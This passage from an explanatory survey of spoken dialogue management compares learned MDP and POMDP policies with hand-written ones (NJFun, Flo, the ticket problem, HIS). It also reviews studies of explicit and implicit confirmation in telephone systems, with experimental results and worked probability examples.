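One published call shows that the learned policy sometimes confirmed details even when confidence was high. The caller asked for winetasting in Lambertville in the morning, and NJFun obtained all three details from that sentence, each with high confidence. It accepted winetasting without comment, then asked the caller to confirm Lambertville, and then the morning. The caller said yes both times, heard about one winery and rated the call "good". A single confidence threshold for the whole system could not produce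 this behaviour.

In *Automatic Optimization of Dialogue Management*, Litman, Kearns and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign that NJFun had the most trouble at the beginning of a call. They also note that the two actions had identical values in several states, so even the trained system still chose between them at random.

### New callers

The researchers then tested the learned policy on 21 other employees, who made 124 calls with the same six tasks. The p-values below give the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two versions were equally good.

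| Measure (range) | Random choices | Learned policy | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three details right (−1 to 1) | 0.048 | 0.274 | 0.059 |
| Partial credit (−1 to 3) | 1.72 | 2.18 | 0.029 |
| Recognition of the details (0 to 3) | 2.48 | 2.67 | 0.038 |
| Rating at the end (−1 to 1) | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| Easy to find a place (1 to 5) | 3.38 | 3.39 | 0.98 |
| Knew what to say (1 to 5) | 3.71 | 3.64 | 0.71 |
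| NJFun understood me (1 to 5) | 3.42 | 3.52 | 0.58 |
| Would use it regularly (1 to 5) | 2.87 | 2.72 | 0.55 |

The top row shows the measure that the policy was trained to raise. Its improvement corresponds to an increase from 52% to 64% in the share of calls where NJFun got everything right, and it narrowly misses the usual 0.05 level of significance. The partial-credit measure gives a point for each correct detail but −1 if any detail is wrong, and the recognition measure gives half a point for a missing detail. Both improved significantly, but all three measures score the same final database search, so they are hardly independent evidence.

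Callers succeeded more often but did not find the system easier to use or feel better understood. Their opinions changed only in that fewer of them gave very good or very bad ratings, which the researchers could not explain.

The gain was also uneven. In the first two tasks, completion fell from 66% under random choices to 55% under the learned policy, a drop that could easily be chance. In the last four, it rose from 46% to 69% (p < 0.001). Singh and colleagues suggest that the policy suits people who already know the system. That is plausible, because the policy opens with "How may I help you?" and a first-time caller has little idea what NJFun can do. But all callers had instructions to do the tasks in the same order, so the later calls differ from the earlier ones in subject as well as in the caller's experience.

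### Against fixed rules

Random choice is a weak baseline, and Frampton and Lemon criticize the experiment for not using a good hand-made policy instead. Litman and colleagues had already acknowledged this limitation when they published their results in 2000, explaining that neither the literature nor their own team agreed on the best hand-made policy. They could still evaluate fixed policies using the calls they had collected. Because the training choices were random, some of the 311 calls happened to contain exactly the choices that a given fixed policy would have made, and each of those calls is a fair test of that policy.

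Singh and colleagues made this comparison for five common policies. Here the average rewards appear as the percentage of calls completed:

| Policy | Matching training calls | Completed | MDP's estimate | p against learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 12 | 83% | 77% | |
| Open questions, always confirm | 11 | 64% | 66% | 0.30 |
| Openness varies during the call | 13 | 46% | 53% | 0.06 |
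| Restrictive questions, never confirm | 11 | 46% | 54% | 0.06 |
| Open questions, never confirm | 15 | 40% | 53% | 0.01 |
| Restrictive questions, always confirm | 5 | 20% | 50% | 0.01 |

The MDP's estimates suggest that the value of confirming depends on the question before it. Always confirming raises the estimate from 53% to 66% after open questions, but lowers it slightly, from 54% to 50%, after restrictive ones. That would make sense if a recognizer limited to town names gets fewer of them wrong, but five calls is a very small sample.

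The top row overstates how well the learned policy performs. Its 12 matching calls were among the 311 that the researchers used to choose it, and a policy picked as the best of trillions on noisy estimates will tend to look better than it is. With new callers it completed 64% of calls, well short of both the 83% and the 77%. The simple rule "ask openly and always confirm" had the same success rate in its 11 calls. Singh and colleagues report that this rule was the fixed policy most like the learned one, and that the difference between the two was not significant. So the experiment supports combining open questions with confirmation, but it is much weaker evidence that the finer distinctions about when to confirm were worth learning.

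The MDP was a reasonable model overall, though its estimate for any one policy could be far off. The researchers drew 1,000 policies at random and compared the MDP's estimate for each with the average reward in its matching calls. The correlation was 0.31, rising to 0.5 for policies with more than ten matching calls. The best-fitting line had a slope close to 1, as it should if the model is right on average.

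### Questions that cost nothing

Questions carried no penalty in NJFun, whereas each one in the voicemail problem subtracted 1 from the reward. A training call could last from three to eleven caller turns, and its reward was +1 or −1 regardless of length. Because rewards were not discounted either, the method would favour any confirmation that made success even slightly more likely, however tedious it was for the caller.

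The caller's time did not count, so when the policy accepted "winery" at high confidence without a check, confirming must have looked no better, or even worse, for getting the answer right. Confirming can make things worse because if the recognizer mishears "yes" as "no", NJFun throws away a correct value and has at most one more attempt to get it back.

But confirming can also look worse because, once NJFun moves on to the town, the state no longer shows whether the caller confirmed the activity. The state keeps only the history feature, which marks trouble if NJFun got no activity, had no confidence in it, or had to ask twice. An activity heard with high confidence on the first attempt is therefore marked "no trouble" whether or not the caller confirmed it.

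As an invented example, suppose such results are right 70% of the time, the system always recognizes "yes" and "no", and nothing else in the call goes wrong. If the system moves on without confirming, 70 of 100 calls succeed. If it confirms, 70 callers say yes and succeed, and 30 say no. The second attempt is right for 21 of those 30, so 91 calls succeed.

The estimated MDP instead produces a policy that moves on without confirming. The 100 unchecked calls and the 70 confirmed ones all reach the next detail in the same state, and 140 of those 170 calls succeed, so the MDP gives that state an 82% chance of success. Its estimate for moving straight on is therefore 82%, while its estimate for confirming is 0.7 × 82% + 0.3 × 70%, or about 79%. The size of the error depends on the numbers, but pooling the two groups always makes moving straight on look better than it is and confirming look worse.

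The designers chose the features and the reward by hand. In *NJFun*, Litman, Singh and colleagues call this the main limitation of their approach, since it offers no guidance on how to choose them. The designers also chose the list of actions, which let NJFun confirm explicitly or not at all. The system therefore could not learn whether an implicit confirmation such as "Ok, Lambertville. What time of day?" would have caught as many errors in fewer turns.

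NJFun also kept only one guess at a time about what the caller wanted. In one training call, the caller wanted a historic site in Stanhope, and the recognizer's output contained "zoo", "historic sites" and "Stanhope". NJFun chose the zoo and asked for confirmation, and the caller said no. The explicit confirmation caught the error, but the system then read out all nine activities and asked again, although the right one had been in its first result. It never recovered the town. When it asked for the time of day, the caller said "Stanhope" and the recognizer returned nothing. NJFun ended up offering 11 historic sites from all over New Jersey, and the caller rated the call "bad".

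## What is gained by keeping several guesses and planning ahead?

In the Stanhope call, a belief state would have kept both "zoo" and "historic sites" as possibilities, giving NJFun a good second guess after the caller's "no".

A system can keep several guesses about what the user wants, track their probabilities carefully, and still plan badly by acting too soon. Between 2000 and 2007, researchers measured, mostly in simulation, how much keeping several guesses and planning ahead each add.

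### The large pizza nobody ordered

*Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Observations for Dialogue Management* (Williams, Poupart and Young, 2008) describes a caller who orders a small pepperoni pizza. The recognizer gets the order right, with a confidence score of 0.83. The system then asks what type of crust the caller wants. The caller says "Uh just normal", which the recognizer returns as "large normal" with a score of 0.35.

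A conventional system stores only one size, so it must either overwrite "small" with "large" or ignore the new result. A system with a belief state instead shifts its probabilities by an amount that depends on the score. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that each score is the probability the recognized size would have if all three sizes had started out equally likely. After the first result, "small" has a probability of 0.83 and the other two sizes 0.085 each. The weak "large" result then lowers "small" to about 0.825 and raises "large" to 0.091. If "large" had also scored 0.83, both sizes would have a probability of 0.48, and asking the user would be justified.

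Williams and Young also use pizza sizes to show how evidence from weak results adds up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a low-scoring result is right half the time and is otherwise equally likely to be either of the other sizes. The recognizer returns "medium" with a low score, and does so again when the system re-asks. A rule that rejects low scores discards both results. Under Bayes' rule, the probability of "medium" rises from 0.33 to 0.5 after the first result and to 0.67 after the second. A third such result would raise it to 0.8.

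### A robot that asked too often

*Spoken Dialogue Management Using Probabilistic Reasoning* (Roy, Pineau and Thrun, 2000) gave an early demonstration of this approach on Flo, a prototype robot assistant for nursing homes. Flo could tell people the time, their medication schedule or what was on television, and could drive to the kitchen or the bedroom. Its microphone was on its body, some way from the speaker, so speech recognition was poor. Its model had 13 states, which represented what the user wanted, and 20 actions, of which ten carried out requests and ten asked clarifying or confirming questions.

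Even 13 states were too many for an exact solution, so the researchers reduced each belief state to its most likely state and its entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread. They reasoned that a household robot usually confuses only similar requests, such as those for the channels ABC and NBC, and is unlikely to mistake a question about television for a request to fetch coffee.

In a published conversation with the robot Flo, the recognizer returned "flo was on abc". The user most likely wanted television information, but the entropy was fairly high, and Flo asked which station. The recognizer returned the same words again, the entropy fell, and Flo read out the ABC schedule. Later, after a garbled request to move, Flo asked where to go, confirmed the place, and only then drove to the bedroom.

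Roy and colleagues compared this POMDP policy with an MDP policy, which treats the most recent result as the truth, over 100 simulated dialogues. The POMDP policy earned an average reward of 230.7 per dialogue and the MDP policy 49.7. The MDP policy's rewards also varied more between dialogues, with a standard deviation of 194, compared with 77 for the POMDP policy. Three people then tried both policies on the robot, in random order and without knowing which was which, and labelled every action as correct, acceptable or wrong.

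| | Reward per action: POMDP | MDP | Errors per request: POMDP | MDP | Time per request: POMDP | MDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 52.2 | 24.8 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 1.90 | 2.00 |
| User 2 | 37.0 | 6.2 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 2.50 | 1.86 |
| User 3 | 49.7 | 45.0 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 1.63 | 1.42 |

The speech recognizer was least accurate with User 2, and for that user the POMDP took about a third longer per request than the other version but made an eighth as many errors. The recognizer was much more accurate with User 3, and the two versions earned nearly the same reward. The theory predicts this, because a system that always recognizes speech correctly has no uncertainty to manage. But three users are too few to establish much, and Roy and colleagues call the test preliminary.

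Roy and colleagues also thought the policy was too cautious, since it kept asking verification questions until it was almost certain. The rewards largely explain this. The policy gained 100 for a right act, lost 100 for most wrong ones and lost about 1 for a relevant question, so a question was worth asking if it raised the chance of a right act by more than about half a percentage point. They suggested increasing the penalty with each further question. They had set the model's numbers by hand and found the policy extremely sensitive to them.

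### Cheap questions and useful ones

*Planning and Acting under Uncertainty* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2001), from Microsoft Research in China, studies the problem with a simulated guide to the Forbidden City in Beijing. A visitor can ask to see a hall or a gate, or ask for the height or size of either. The model also includes whether the visitor is silent or talking to somebody else, and whether the microphone has failed. It has 40 states and 18 actions, and the actions include ignoring what the system heard and starting to troubleshoot.

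Zhang and colleagues criticized the use of entropy on Flo. If a visitor wants to see the gate, it doesn't matter whether the model rates "height" or "size" as the more likely property. Entropy still includes that uncertainty, so it can be high even when the right action is clear.

Policies from several approximate planning methods ran for 10,000 steps each, and their actions were counted. Re-asking lost 4 points, asking for part of the request (such as the place) lost 2, and stating a guess for the visitor to accept or deny lost 1. A completely right act earned 10 points, and wrong ones lost between 10 and 20.

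| Planning method | Re-asked | Asked for part of the request | Stated a guess | Right acts | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes all doubt will end after the next action | 0 | 0 | 7,616 | 419 | −1,985 |
| The same, with one step of real look-ahead | 824 | 850 | 3,125 | 3,124 | 19,049 |
| Plans from a sample of belief states | 1,011 | 2,534 | 1,068 | 3,952 | 28,986 |

The first method never asked an open question. It assumed that the visitor's request would be known on the next turn whatever it did, so it treated all questions as equally informative and picked one with a low penalty. As a result, it spent three-quarters of its steps stating guesses and rarely got far enough to act. The third method stated far fewer guesses and asked questions that narrowed down the request, despite their higher penalties.

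When Zhang and colleagues made the simulated world noisier, the total fell to 12,407 for the third method, which planned properly from uncertain beliefs, and to 2,693 for the second, which used a rough approximation. Proper planning had a larger relative advantage in the noisier world. However, they wrote all the probabilities by hand and deliberately made breakdowns common, and no visitors used the policies.

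### Six tickets and sixteen actions

Williams and Young compared a POMDP with a wider range of alternatives, using a test problem that Williams and colleagues had introduced in 2005. A caller wants a ticket from one of three cities to another, which makes six possible goals, all equally likely at the start. The system has 16 actions. It can greet the caller, ask for the departure or destination city, confirm any of the three cities as either one, issue any of the six tickets, or give up.

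The caller can respond in 18 ways, including saying "yes", giving a full itinerary or staying silent. The model also tracks which details the caller has mentioned and confirmed, and whether this is the first turn, for another 18 possible combinations. This makes 6 × 18 × 18 = 1,944 hidden states, plus one for the end of the call.

| Outcome or action | Reward |
|---|---|
| Issue the right ticket | +10 |
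| Issue the wrong ticket | −10 |
| Give up | −5 |
| Confirm a city the caller has not mentioned | −3 |
| Any other turn | −1 |

A greeting after the first turn carries a penalty of 100, which rules it out. The −3 keeps the system polite, since opening with "Are you leaving from Boston?" might otherwise be efficient. These numbers also limit how long a call is worth continuing. A system that asks questions for 15 turns and then issues the right ticket earns 10 − 15 = −5, the same as a system that gives up at once. In the experiments, each turn also counted for 5% less than the one before it, which moves the break-even point to between 13 and 14 turns.

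The simulated recognizer makes an error with a fixed probability, which the researchers varied from 0 to 0.65. When it makes an error, it returns one of the other 17 possible utterances, each equally likely.

### Where a single guess runs out

The simplest baseline was an MDP with 11 states. Nine of them record whether the system has heard nothing, heard a value or confirmed one for each of the two cities, and the other two are a start and an end state. Williams and Young found that the POMDP's advantage over this MDP grew as errors became more common and disappeared when there were none.

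With perfect recognition, the first mention of a city identifies it, so a single guess captures all the evidence. Once recognition errors occur, the MDP's state omits some of the evidence. For example, "heard but not confirmed" is the same state whether the recognizer has returned one city twice or two different cities. The chance of at least one error in two answers is about 10% at an error rate of 0.05, 51% at 0.3 and 88% at 0.65, so evidence that this MDP cannot represent becomes more common as the error rate rises.

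The obvious fix is to add confidence scores, as NJFun did. Williams and colleagues split the scores into two bands and recorded the band for each value and each confirmation. This raises the possibilities per city from three to seven and the total number of states to 51. Three bands would need 171 states, or more than 28,000 for a booking with four details instead of two.

The MDP learned its policy by trial and error over about 125,000 simulated turns, and the researchers tested it on 10,000 dialogues. Of the boundaries they tried between the two score bands, the one that put equal numbers of scores in each band worked best. The POMDP still did better at every error rate above zero, and adding a third band did not improve the MDP.

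The POMDP does not need bands. In the test problem, when the recognizer returns an utterance with score $c$, the odds that the caller said this and not some other particular utterance change by a factor of

$$\frac{17\,(1-p)}{p} \times e^{a(2c-1)}$$

where $p$ is the error rate and $a$ controls how informative the scores are. When $a$ is 0 the scores are useless, and as $a$ rises, right results cluster near 1 and wrong ones near 0. The first part of the formula comes from the recognizer's output and the second from its score.

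At an error rate of 0.5 with $a = 1$, a result that scores 0.9 multiplies the odds by about 38, and a result that scores 0.1 multiplies them by 7.6. Two results that score 0.1 and agree multiply the odds by 58, so they are stronger evidence than one result that scores 0.9, although almost any threshold would reject both weak results.

Williams and colleagues varied $a$ from 0 to 5 and found that better scores helped every system, and helped most at 0.5, the highest error rate they tried. When the recognizer is usually right, its output alone is strong evidence, so the score adds little.

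Williams and colleagues also compared two ways of computing the POMDP policy. One used the scores in planning, while the other used them only during the call, to update the belief state. The two performed about equally well. Williams and colleagues suggested that this may be because most calls lasted only a handful of turns, and left open whether the result would hold for larger problems.

### Buying a ticket on a coin toss

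To see what planning adds, Williams and Young compared the POMDP with a greedy manager, which also keeps a belief state but always takes the action with the highest expected reward on the current turn. It looks less far ahead than one-step look-ahead, which counts the value of the next answer. Williams and colleagues similarly describe an earlier proposal by Tim Paek and Eric Horvitz as a POMDP that ignores all later rewards.

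In the ticket problem, asking a question earns −1. Issuing a ticket that is right with probability $p$ earns $10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10$ on average, which is more than −1 when $p$ is above 0.45. A manager that maximizes only the current turn's reward can therefore issue a ticket that is more likely wrong than right.

If the system is sure of the departure city and thinks the two possible destinations are equally likely, issuing either ticket has an expected reward of 0, so the greedy manager issues one. A planner would ask for the destination. With an error rate of 0.3 and a caller who always answers with "to" and the city, the recognizer names one of the two destinations 72% of the time, and about 97.5% of those results are right. If it returns anything else, the system can ask again. This plan has an expected discounted reward of about 7.5. The POMDP asked more questions than the greedy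 manager because its planning took into account the better tickets those questions made possible.

A designer can make a greedy manager more careful by raising the penalty for a wrong ticket. If the penalty were 100 instead of 10, the manager would wait until it was 90% sure. But the penalty would no longer measure how bad a wrong ticket is. It would in effect be a hand-set threshold, and the designer would have to choose it again whenever the recognizer changed. The greedy manager also has no way to choose between questions, since asking for the departure, asking for the destination and confirming a city the caller has already mentioned all earn −1.

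### Three flowcharts

The other three policies in the comparison were the kind a designer would write by hand. They all greet the caller and then collect the two cities.

| Controller | Confirms each city? | After a contradictory or nonsensical result |
|---|---|---|
| HC1 | No | Repeats the question |
| HC2 | No | Gives up |
| HC3 | Yes | Confirms the new value if it contradicts the old one, otherwise repeats the question |

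HC3 did worst at every error rate, although it is the most careful. For each city, it needs the results of a question and a check to agree, and the extra turns lowered its score more than the added accuracy raised it. At an error rate of 0, the two checks take two turns and catch no errors. At higher error rates they take longer, because HC3 has to repeat a check whenever the recognizer garbles the reply. Even when both cities are right and the caller says "yes" both times, the checks take at least 2.9 turns on average at an error rate of 0.3, and four at 0.5.

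Confirmations also lose their main advantage in the test problem, because the simulated recognizer gets "yes" and "no" wrong as often as city names. A confirmation could also give less information than the original question, since "no" rules out one city while "from Boston" picks one out of three. The result depends on the rewards too. If the penalty for a wrong ticket had been 100, confirming everything might well have been a good rule.

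Williams and colleagues then improved these controllers without redesigning them. They treated each box in the flowchart as a plan: do this action, then follow the arrows. The value of starting from box $n$ when the true state is $s$ is

$$v_n(s) = R(s,a_n) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \sum_{o} P(s' \mid s,a_n)\, P(o \mid s',a_n)\, v_{l(n,o)}(s')$$

where $a_n$ is the action in box $n$ and $l(n,o)$ is the box that the arrow for observation $o$ leads to. There is one such equation for each box and state, and a computer solves them all together before any calls take place.

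During a call, the system tracks its belief state and ignores the arrows. At each turn it averages each box's values over its beliefs, then takes the action in the box with the highest average. It can therefore skip ahead or go back where the designer drew no arrow. In HC2, for example, the arrow after a contradictory result leads straight to giving up. With a belief state, the system can ask again if one more answer is likely to resolve the contradiction.

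If the model is right, this method does at least as well on average as the original flowchart. In 10,000 simulated calls per controller at each error rate from 0.05 to 0.65, the improved flowchart did significantly better than the original in almost all cases. In many cases it came close to the full POMDP policy, which Williams and colleagues treated as the practical upper limit. So in this small problem, a system could get a good part of the gain by keeping several guesses and planning only along paths a designer had already drawn.

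### A world that matched the model

Williams and colleagues generated their simulated test calls from the same probabilities that the planner had used to compute the POMDP's policy. The planner therefore had exact figures for how often the recognizer failed and how callers replied to each question, which no real telephone service could supply. The MDPs had to learn the effects of their actions by trial and error, though with a great deal of practice. Roy and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues also ran their simulated comparisons inside the planner's own model, which is why Flo's three human users matter despite their small number.

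Williams and Young made their simulated callers more realistic by estimating their behaviour from the 144 dialogues in the SACTI-1 corpus instead of inventing it. But the simulated callers still replied in a fixed pattern, which leaves out callers whose speech changes when they are frustrated.

Later work treated the model itself as uncertain. Doshi, Pineau and Roy (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning with Limited Reinforcement*, point out that most POMDPs have many parameters that are hard to set from knowledge of the task alone. They added those parameters to the hidden state, so the system could ask questions to improve its model as well as questions about the current request. *Spoken language interaction with model uncertainty* (2008) attributes remaining errors in robots' decisions to the difficulty of building a complete model of how people speak and behave.

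The model's size was the other obstacle. With three cities it has 1,945 states, but the number of itineraries and the number of things a caller might say both grow with the square of the number of cities. By the same count, 1,000 cities would need about 18 trillion states. Young and colleagues conclude that practical systems cannot use exact POMDPs and have to rely on approximations.

The simulated recognizer's errors were also unusually harmless. They were spread evenly over 17 alternatives and were independent from one turn to the next, so the same wrong result almost never came up twice. At an error rate of 0.3, any particular wrong utterance would be returned twice in about one of every 3,200 pairs of attempts. A planner that assumes errors of this kind will treat two matching results as near proof, multiplying the odds that they are correct by about 1,600. The Communicator's recognizer,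 by contrast, returned "Hilton" for "Hamilton" twice in a row.

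## How should the question be put: explicit check, implicit check or asking again?

A real speech recognizer handles "yes" far better than "Boston". The simulated recognizer in the ticket problem did not, which helped make confirming everything such a poor rule there. But real callers also give replies that a simulated caller with a fixed pattern never would, especially after a wrong guess, when the system most needs to understand them.

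### What callers say to a wrong guess

Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues (2001), in *Error Detection in Spoken Human-Machine Interaction*, studied 120 calls to two Dutch train-timetable systems, with 20 people making three queries to each. One system used mostly implicit confirmations and the other used only explicit ones. The researchers collected 487 confirmations with the callers' replies, then excluded 44 where the caller had accepted a wrong guess, had no chance to reply properly, or had changed the subject. In 145 of the remaining 443, the system's guess contained an error, which came either from the recognizer or from a default assumption, such as that the caller wanted to travel today.

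| | Explicit, guess right | Explicit, guess wrong | Implicit, guess right | Implicit, guess wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of replies | 211 | 116 | 87 | 29 |
| Average length in words | 1.7 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 7.1 |
| Silence | 0% | 2.6% | 3.4% | 10.3% |
| "Yes" or similar | 92.8% | 6.1% | 0% | 0% |
| "No" or similar | 0% | 56.6% | 0% | 15.4% |
| Corrects a detail | 0% | 72.6% | 0% | 92.3% |
| Repeats a detail | 8.5% | 23.9% | 2.4% | 61% |
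| Unusual word order | 3.3% | 4.4% | 1.2% | 26.9% |
| Adds a new detail | 11.4% | 12.4% | 53.6% | 36.5% |

Callers answered explicit confirmations with a clear "yes" when the guess was right, but only 57% of the replies to a wrong guess contained a "no". Another 37% contained neither word, and Krahmer and colleagues point out that some callers reject a guess simply by correcting it. A recognizer that detects only "yes" and "no" will therefore fail on many replies to wrong guesses. A system that treated every reply without a "yes" as a rejection would catch 94% of the wrong guesses, and 88% of the replies it flagged would be responses to wrong guesses.

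After an implicit confirmation, the system has no such shortcut. Callers hardly ever said "no" to a wrong guess, because the system had asked them about something else. Nine in ten corrected the wrong detail, but they did it in replies of seven words on average, and more than a quarter used an unusual word order, such as "Where I want to go to is Amsterdam". To notice the objection, the system has to pick out a city name from a long, unpredictable sentence, just after it has failed to recognize the same name in an easier one. (Only 29 replies fall in this group, so the percentages are rough.)

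Implicit checks also save fewer turns than intended, because users often reply without the new detail that the check is meant to elicit. About half of the replies added one when the system's guess was right, and about a third did when it was wrong.

One caller wanted to travel from Eindhoven to Reuver. The system asked on what day the caller wanted to travel from Eindhoven to Winsum, and then on what day from Eindhoven to Utrecht. The caller said Reuver each time. The system then checked all the details explicitly, asking whether the caller wanted to go from Eindhoven to Zutphen that day at 20.00. When the caller said no and repeated Reuver, the system discarded everything, including the correct departure station, day and time, and asked from which station to which station the caller wanted to travel.

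The last question was explicit, but it covered four details at once, so "no" didn't show which one was wrong. Suppose each detail is right 85% of the time, independently of the others. Checking them one at a time shows which are wrong, but takes four turns even when all are right. A single check of all four gets a "yes" 52% of the time and saves three turns. Otherwise, the system learns only that something is wrong, unless it also understands the user's correction.

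Krahmer and colleagues also trained a program to tell from a reply whether the system's last guess had been wrong. It compared each reply with the most similar ones in its memory and was right for 96.9% of the 487 pairs, against 68.2% for always assuming the guess was right. Two facts alone, whether the caller had said "yes" and how many details the caller had corrected, gave 96.1%. But people had labelled those facts by hand, and detecting that a caller has corrected a detail is most of the problem. The researchers call the result a topline and cite later work that reached 90% with information available to a running system.

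### What the extra turns buy

*Metrics for evaluating dialogue strategies in a spoken language system*, by Danieli and Gerbino, reports the results of two 1993 trials at CSELT, a telecommunications laboratory in Turin. Callers tried two versions of a train-timetable system that used the same recognizer. One version confirmed explicitly and told callers to answer yes or no. The other usually confirmed several details implicitly while asking for the next one. Each person called each version at least twice. The first trial used 20 people who had never used a computerized telephone service, and the second used 15 of the laboratory's staff.

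| | Newcomers: explicit | Newcomers: implicit | Staff: explicit | Staff: implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that got the information | 77.6% | 51.0% | 96.6% | 83.3% |
| Turns per call | 20 | 11 | 21 | 11 |
| Time per call | 5 min 15 s | 3 min 20 s | 5 min 9 s | 2 min 59 s |
| Turns spent on corrections | 10.0% | 27.0% | 9.5% | 15.0% |

The recognizer was poor even by the standards of the time, and the system understood only 51% of the newcomers' sentences and 59% of the staff's. Under those conditions, the version with explicit checks succeeded more often with both groups, but its calls took nearly twice as many turns.

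Whether that trade-off was worthwhile depends on what callers do after a failed call. If they ring again until they succeed, with the same chance of success each time, the implicit version would get newcomers the information only slightly faster on average (6 minutes 32 seconds, compared with 6 minutes 46 seconds for the explicit version), but it would be much faster for staff (3 minutes 35 seconds, compared with 5 minutes 20 seconds). The explicit version is clearly better for callers who would give up after one failure or act on wrong information without realizing it.

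The versions also differed in ways unrelated to confirmation. The explicit version could fall back on single words and spelling, and it used the context of each narrow question to interpret the reply. It also answered questions about fares and sleeping cars, which made its calls longer. The implicit version could not change its method when it ran into trouble, and after three failed requests for repetition it told the caller to contact a human operator. The experiment compares two complete designs, so the form of the question explains only part of the difference.

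The trade-off itself is easy to write down. Suppose the system's guess is right with probability $p$. An explicit check takes one turn and, to keep things simple, always catches a wrong guess. An implicit check takes no extra turn if the guess is right. If the guess is wrong, sorting it out takes $r$ more turns than it would after an explicit check, and a share $u$ of the errors goes unnoticed, each with a penalty of $M$ turns. The implicit check is better when

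$$(1-p)(r + uM) < 1$$

With invented values of two extra turns, one unnoticed error in five and a penalty of 20, the bracket is 6, so the system should confirm implicitly when its guess is more than 83% likely to be right. With a penalty of 100, the bracket is 22 and the system must be more than 95% sure. A final check of all the details before the system acts lowers $u$, which makes implicit confirmation reasonable at lower probabilities. Krahmer and colleagues' table suggests that $r$ is well above zero, because a long correction is harder to understand than a short one. The table gives no estimate of $u$, because the researchers excluded replies in which callers accepted a wrong guess.

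### Changing the form during a call

A fixed rule has to suit both the newcomers and the staff. TOOT, a train-timetable system from AT&T Labs, let its users choose instead. *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System*, by Litman and Pan, describes settings for confirming explicitly, implicitly or not at all. Even with confirmation off, TOOT checked the whole request once before searching. It also had three settings for who led the conversation, ranging from asking for one detail at a time to asking "How may I help you?" and letting callers ignore its questions.

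In the experiment, 20 novice users each did four tasks. Half started with the most cautious settings, where the system led and confirmed explicitly, and half with the most open ones, where the user led and the system confirmed nothing until the end. In each half, five people could say "change strategy" at any point and pick new settings, and the other five could not.

| | Cautious, fixed | Cautious, changeable | Open, fixed | Open, changeable |
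|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition score | 88.4% | 82.6% | 57.9% | 75.9% |
| Knew what to say (1 to 5) | 4.69 | 4.45 | 3.01 | 3.85 |
| Would use it regularly (1 to 5) | 3.50 | 3.60 | 1.70 | 3.80 |

Users who could change the settings completed 80% of their tasks, compared with 55% for those who could not (p < 0.03). Of the users who could change them, all five who started with the open settings did so, in 11 of their 20 calls. Three of the five who started with the cautious settings made a change, in six of their 20 calls. Users seemed to know when the system was not working for them, and those it served worst gained the most from being able to change it.

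The experiment doesn't separate the effect of how the system confirmed from the effect of how it asked the question before. The cautious settings changed both, and the people who started with the open settings changed who led the conversation more often than they changed the confirmations. The better recognition may therefore come mostly from narrower questions. NJFun's calls also suggest this, since confirming seemed to help after open questions but not after restrictive ones. With five people in each group, one or two unusually clear speakers could also have shifted the averages.

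Users need some training to manage the system themselves, so Litman and Pan (2000), in *Predicting and Adapting to Poor Speech Recognition in a Spoken Dialogue System*, built a version of TOOT that changed its own settings. They labelled 120 earlier calls as bad if the recognizer had got more than 11% of the caller's utterances wrong and good otherwise, then trained a program to tell them apart using 23 features of the call. The best rule used only one feature. It classified a call as bad if more than 3% of its utterances were probable errors, meaning that their confidence scores were below −4 (scores closer to zero are better). This rule was right for almost 80% of the calls, compared with 62% for calling every one bad.

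TOOT began with the open settings and applied the rule once the caller had spoken four times. If the rule classified the call as bad, TOOT became one step more cautious, moving from no confirmation to implicit, then to explicit, and restarted the count after each change. One utterance in four is 25%, so a single low score was enough to exceed the 3% limit. TOOT could not move back towards the open settings, even if the rest of the call went perfectly.

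In one call, a person wanted to go from Baltimore to New York on Sunday evening. The recognizer returned "DC", "Thursday" and later "Chicago". After TOOT first changed its settings, it repeated what it had heard ("I heard you say go to Chicago on Tuesday around 8:45 am") but then asked whether to search for the whole wrong journey. The caller could only say no and start again. After the second change, TOOT asked for each of the four details separately and checked each one. The recognizer got all nine remaining answers right, five of which were "yes". Litman and Pan report that a version of TOOT that could change its settings in this way had a significantly higher rate of task success than one that could not.

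### A planner that chooses the form

TOOT's rule switched the whole system from one form of confirmation to another, whereas a POMDP can choose the form again at every turn. The Hidden Information State system, which Cambridge University researchers built to recommend restaurants, bars and hotels in an invented town, is a larger example than the ticket problem. Young, Schatzmann and colleagues explain in *The Hidden Information State Approach to Dialog Management* how they made it small enough to compute. The system starts with all user goals in a single group and splits a group only when the user mentions something that distinguishes its members, such as wanting a bar.

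The policy uses an even simpler summary, which keeps only the one or two most probable goals and a short description of the conversation. It picks a general kind of response, such as a confirmation, and hand-written rules fill in the details. The reward is −1 for each system turn and +20 for recommending a place that meets all the user's requirements. The system started with random choices and needed about 100,000 dialogues with a user simulator to settle on a policy.

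A published conversation shows several of these forms. The user asks for a restaurant, and the system implicitly confirms a wrong guess: "You want a hotel? Whereabouts?" The user objects, and the system checks explicitly: "Do you want a hotel?" The user repeats, "I want a restaurant." According to Young and colleagues, the system now gives hotels and restaurants similar probabilities, and it asks the user to choose between them. The reply is still ambiguous, so the system asks, "You want a restaurant?" and gets a "yes". It then checks "restaurant" and "Russian food" together, and when the user adds "somewhere nice and expensive", it recommends the Siberian Tiger.

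The form of the question depended on the system's beliefs. The system confirmed implicitly while it had one leading guess, checked explicitly when the user contradicted that guess, offered a choice when two guesses were equally likely, and acted when one was clearly the most likely. This pattern is sensible, though no one had programmed it as a rule. But a single dialogue can't show at what probability the policy switched forms, and the system's first implicit confirmation was a mistake that took three more questions to correct.

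A system can also offer the user a choice, instead of confirming one guess or asking again. This suits a system with two strong guesses, because the user can answer by repeating one of two words the system has just said, and either answer settles the matter. A "no" to "Do you want a hotel?" would leave both restaurants and bars possible.

That user never said "no" to the wrong hotel, much like many of Krahmer and colleagues' callers. The system can still use such a reply because its belief update has a term for how users answer each question. Keizer, Gašić and colleagues, in *Modelling User Behaviour in the HIS-POMDP Dialogue Manager*, split this term into two factors:

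$$P(u' \mid g', a) \approx P(\text{type of } u' \mid \text{type of } a) \times P(\text{match} \mid g', a)$$

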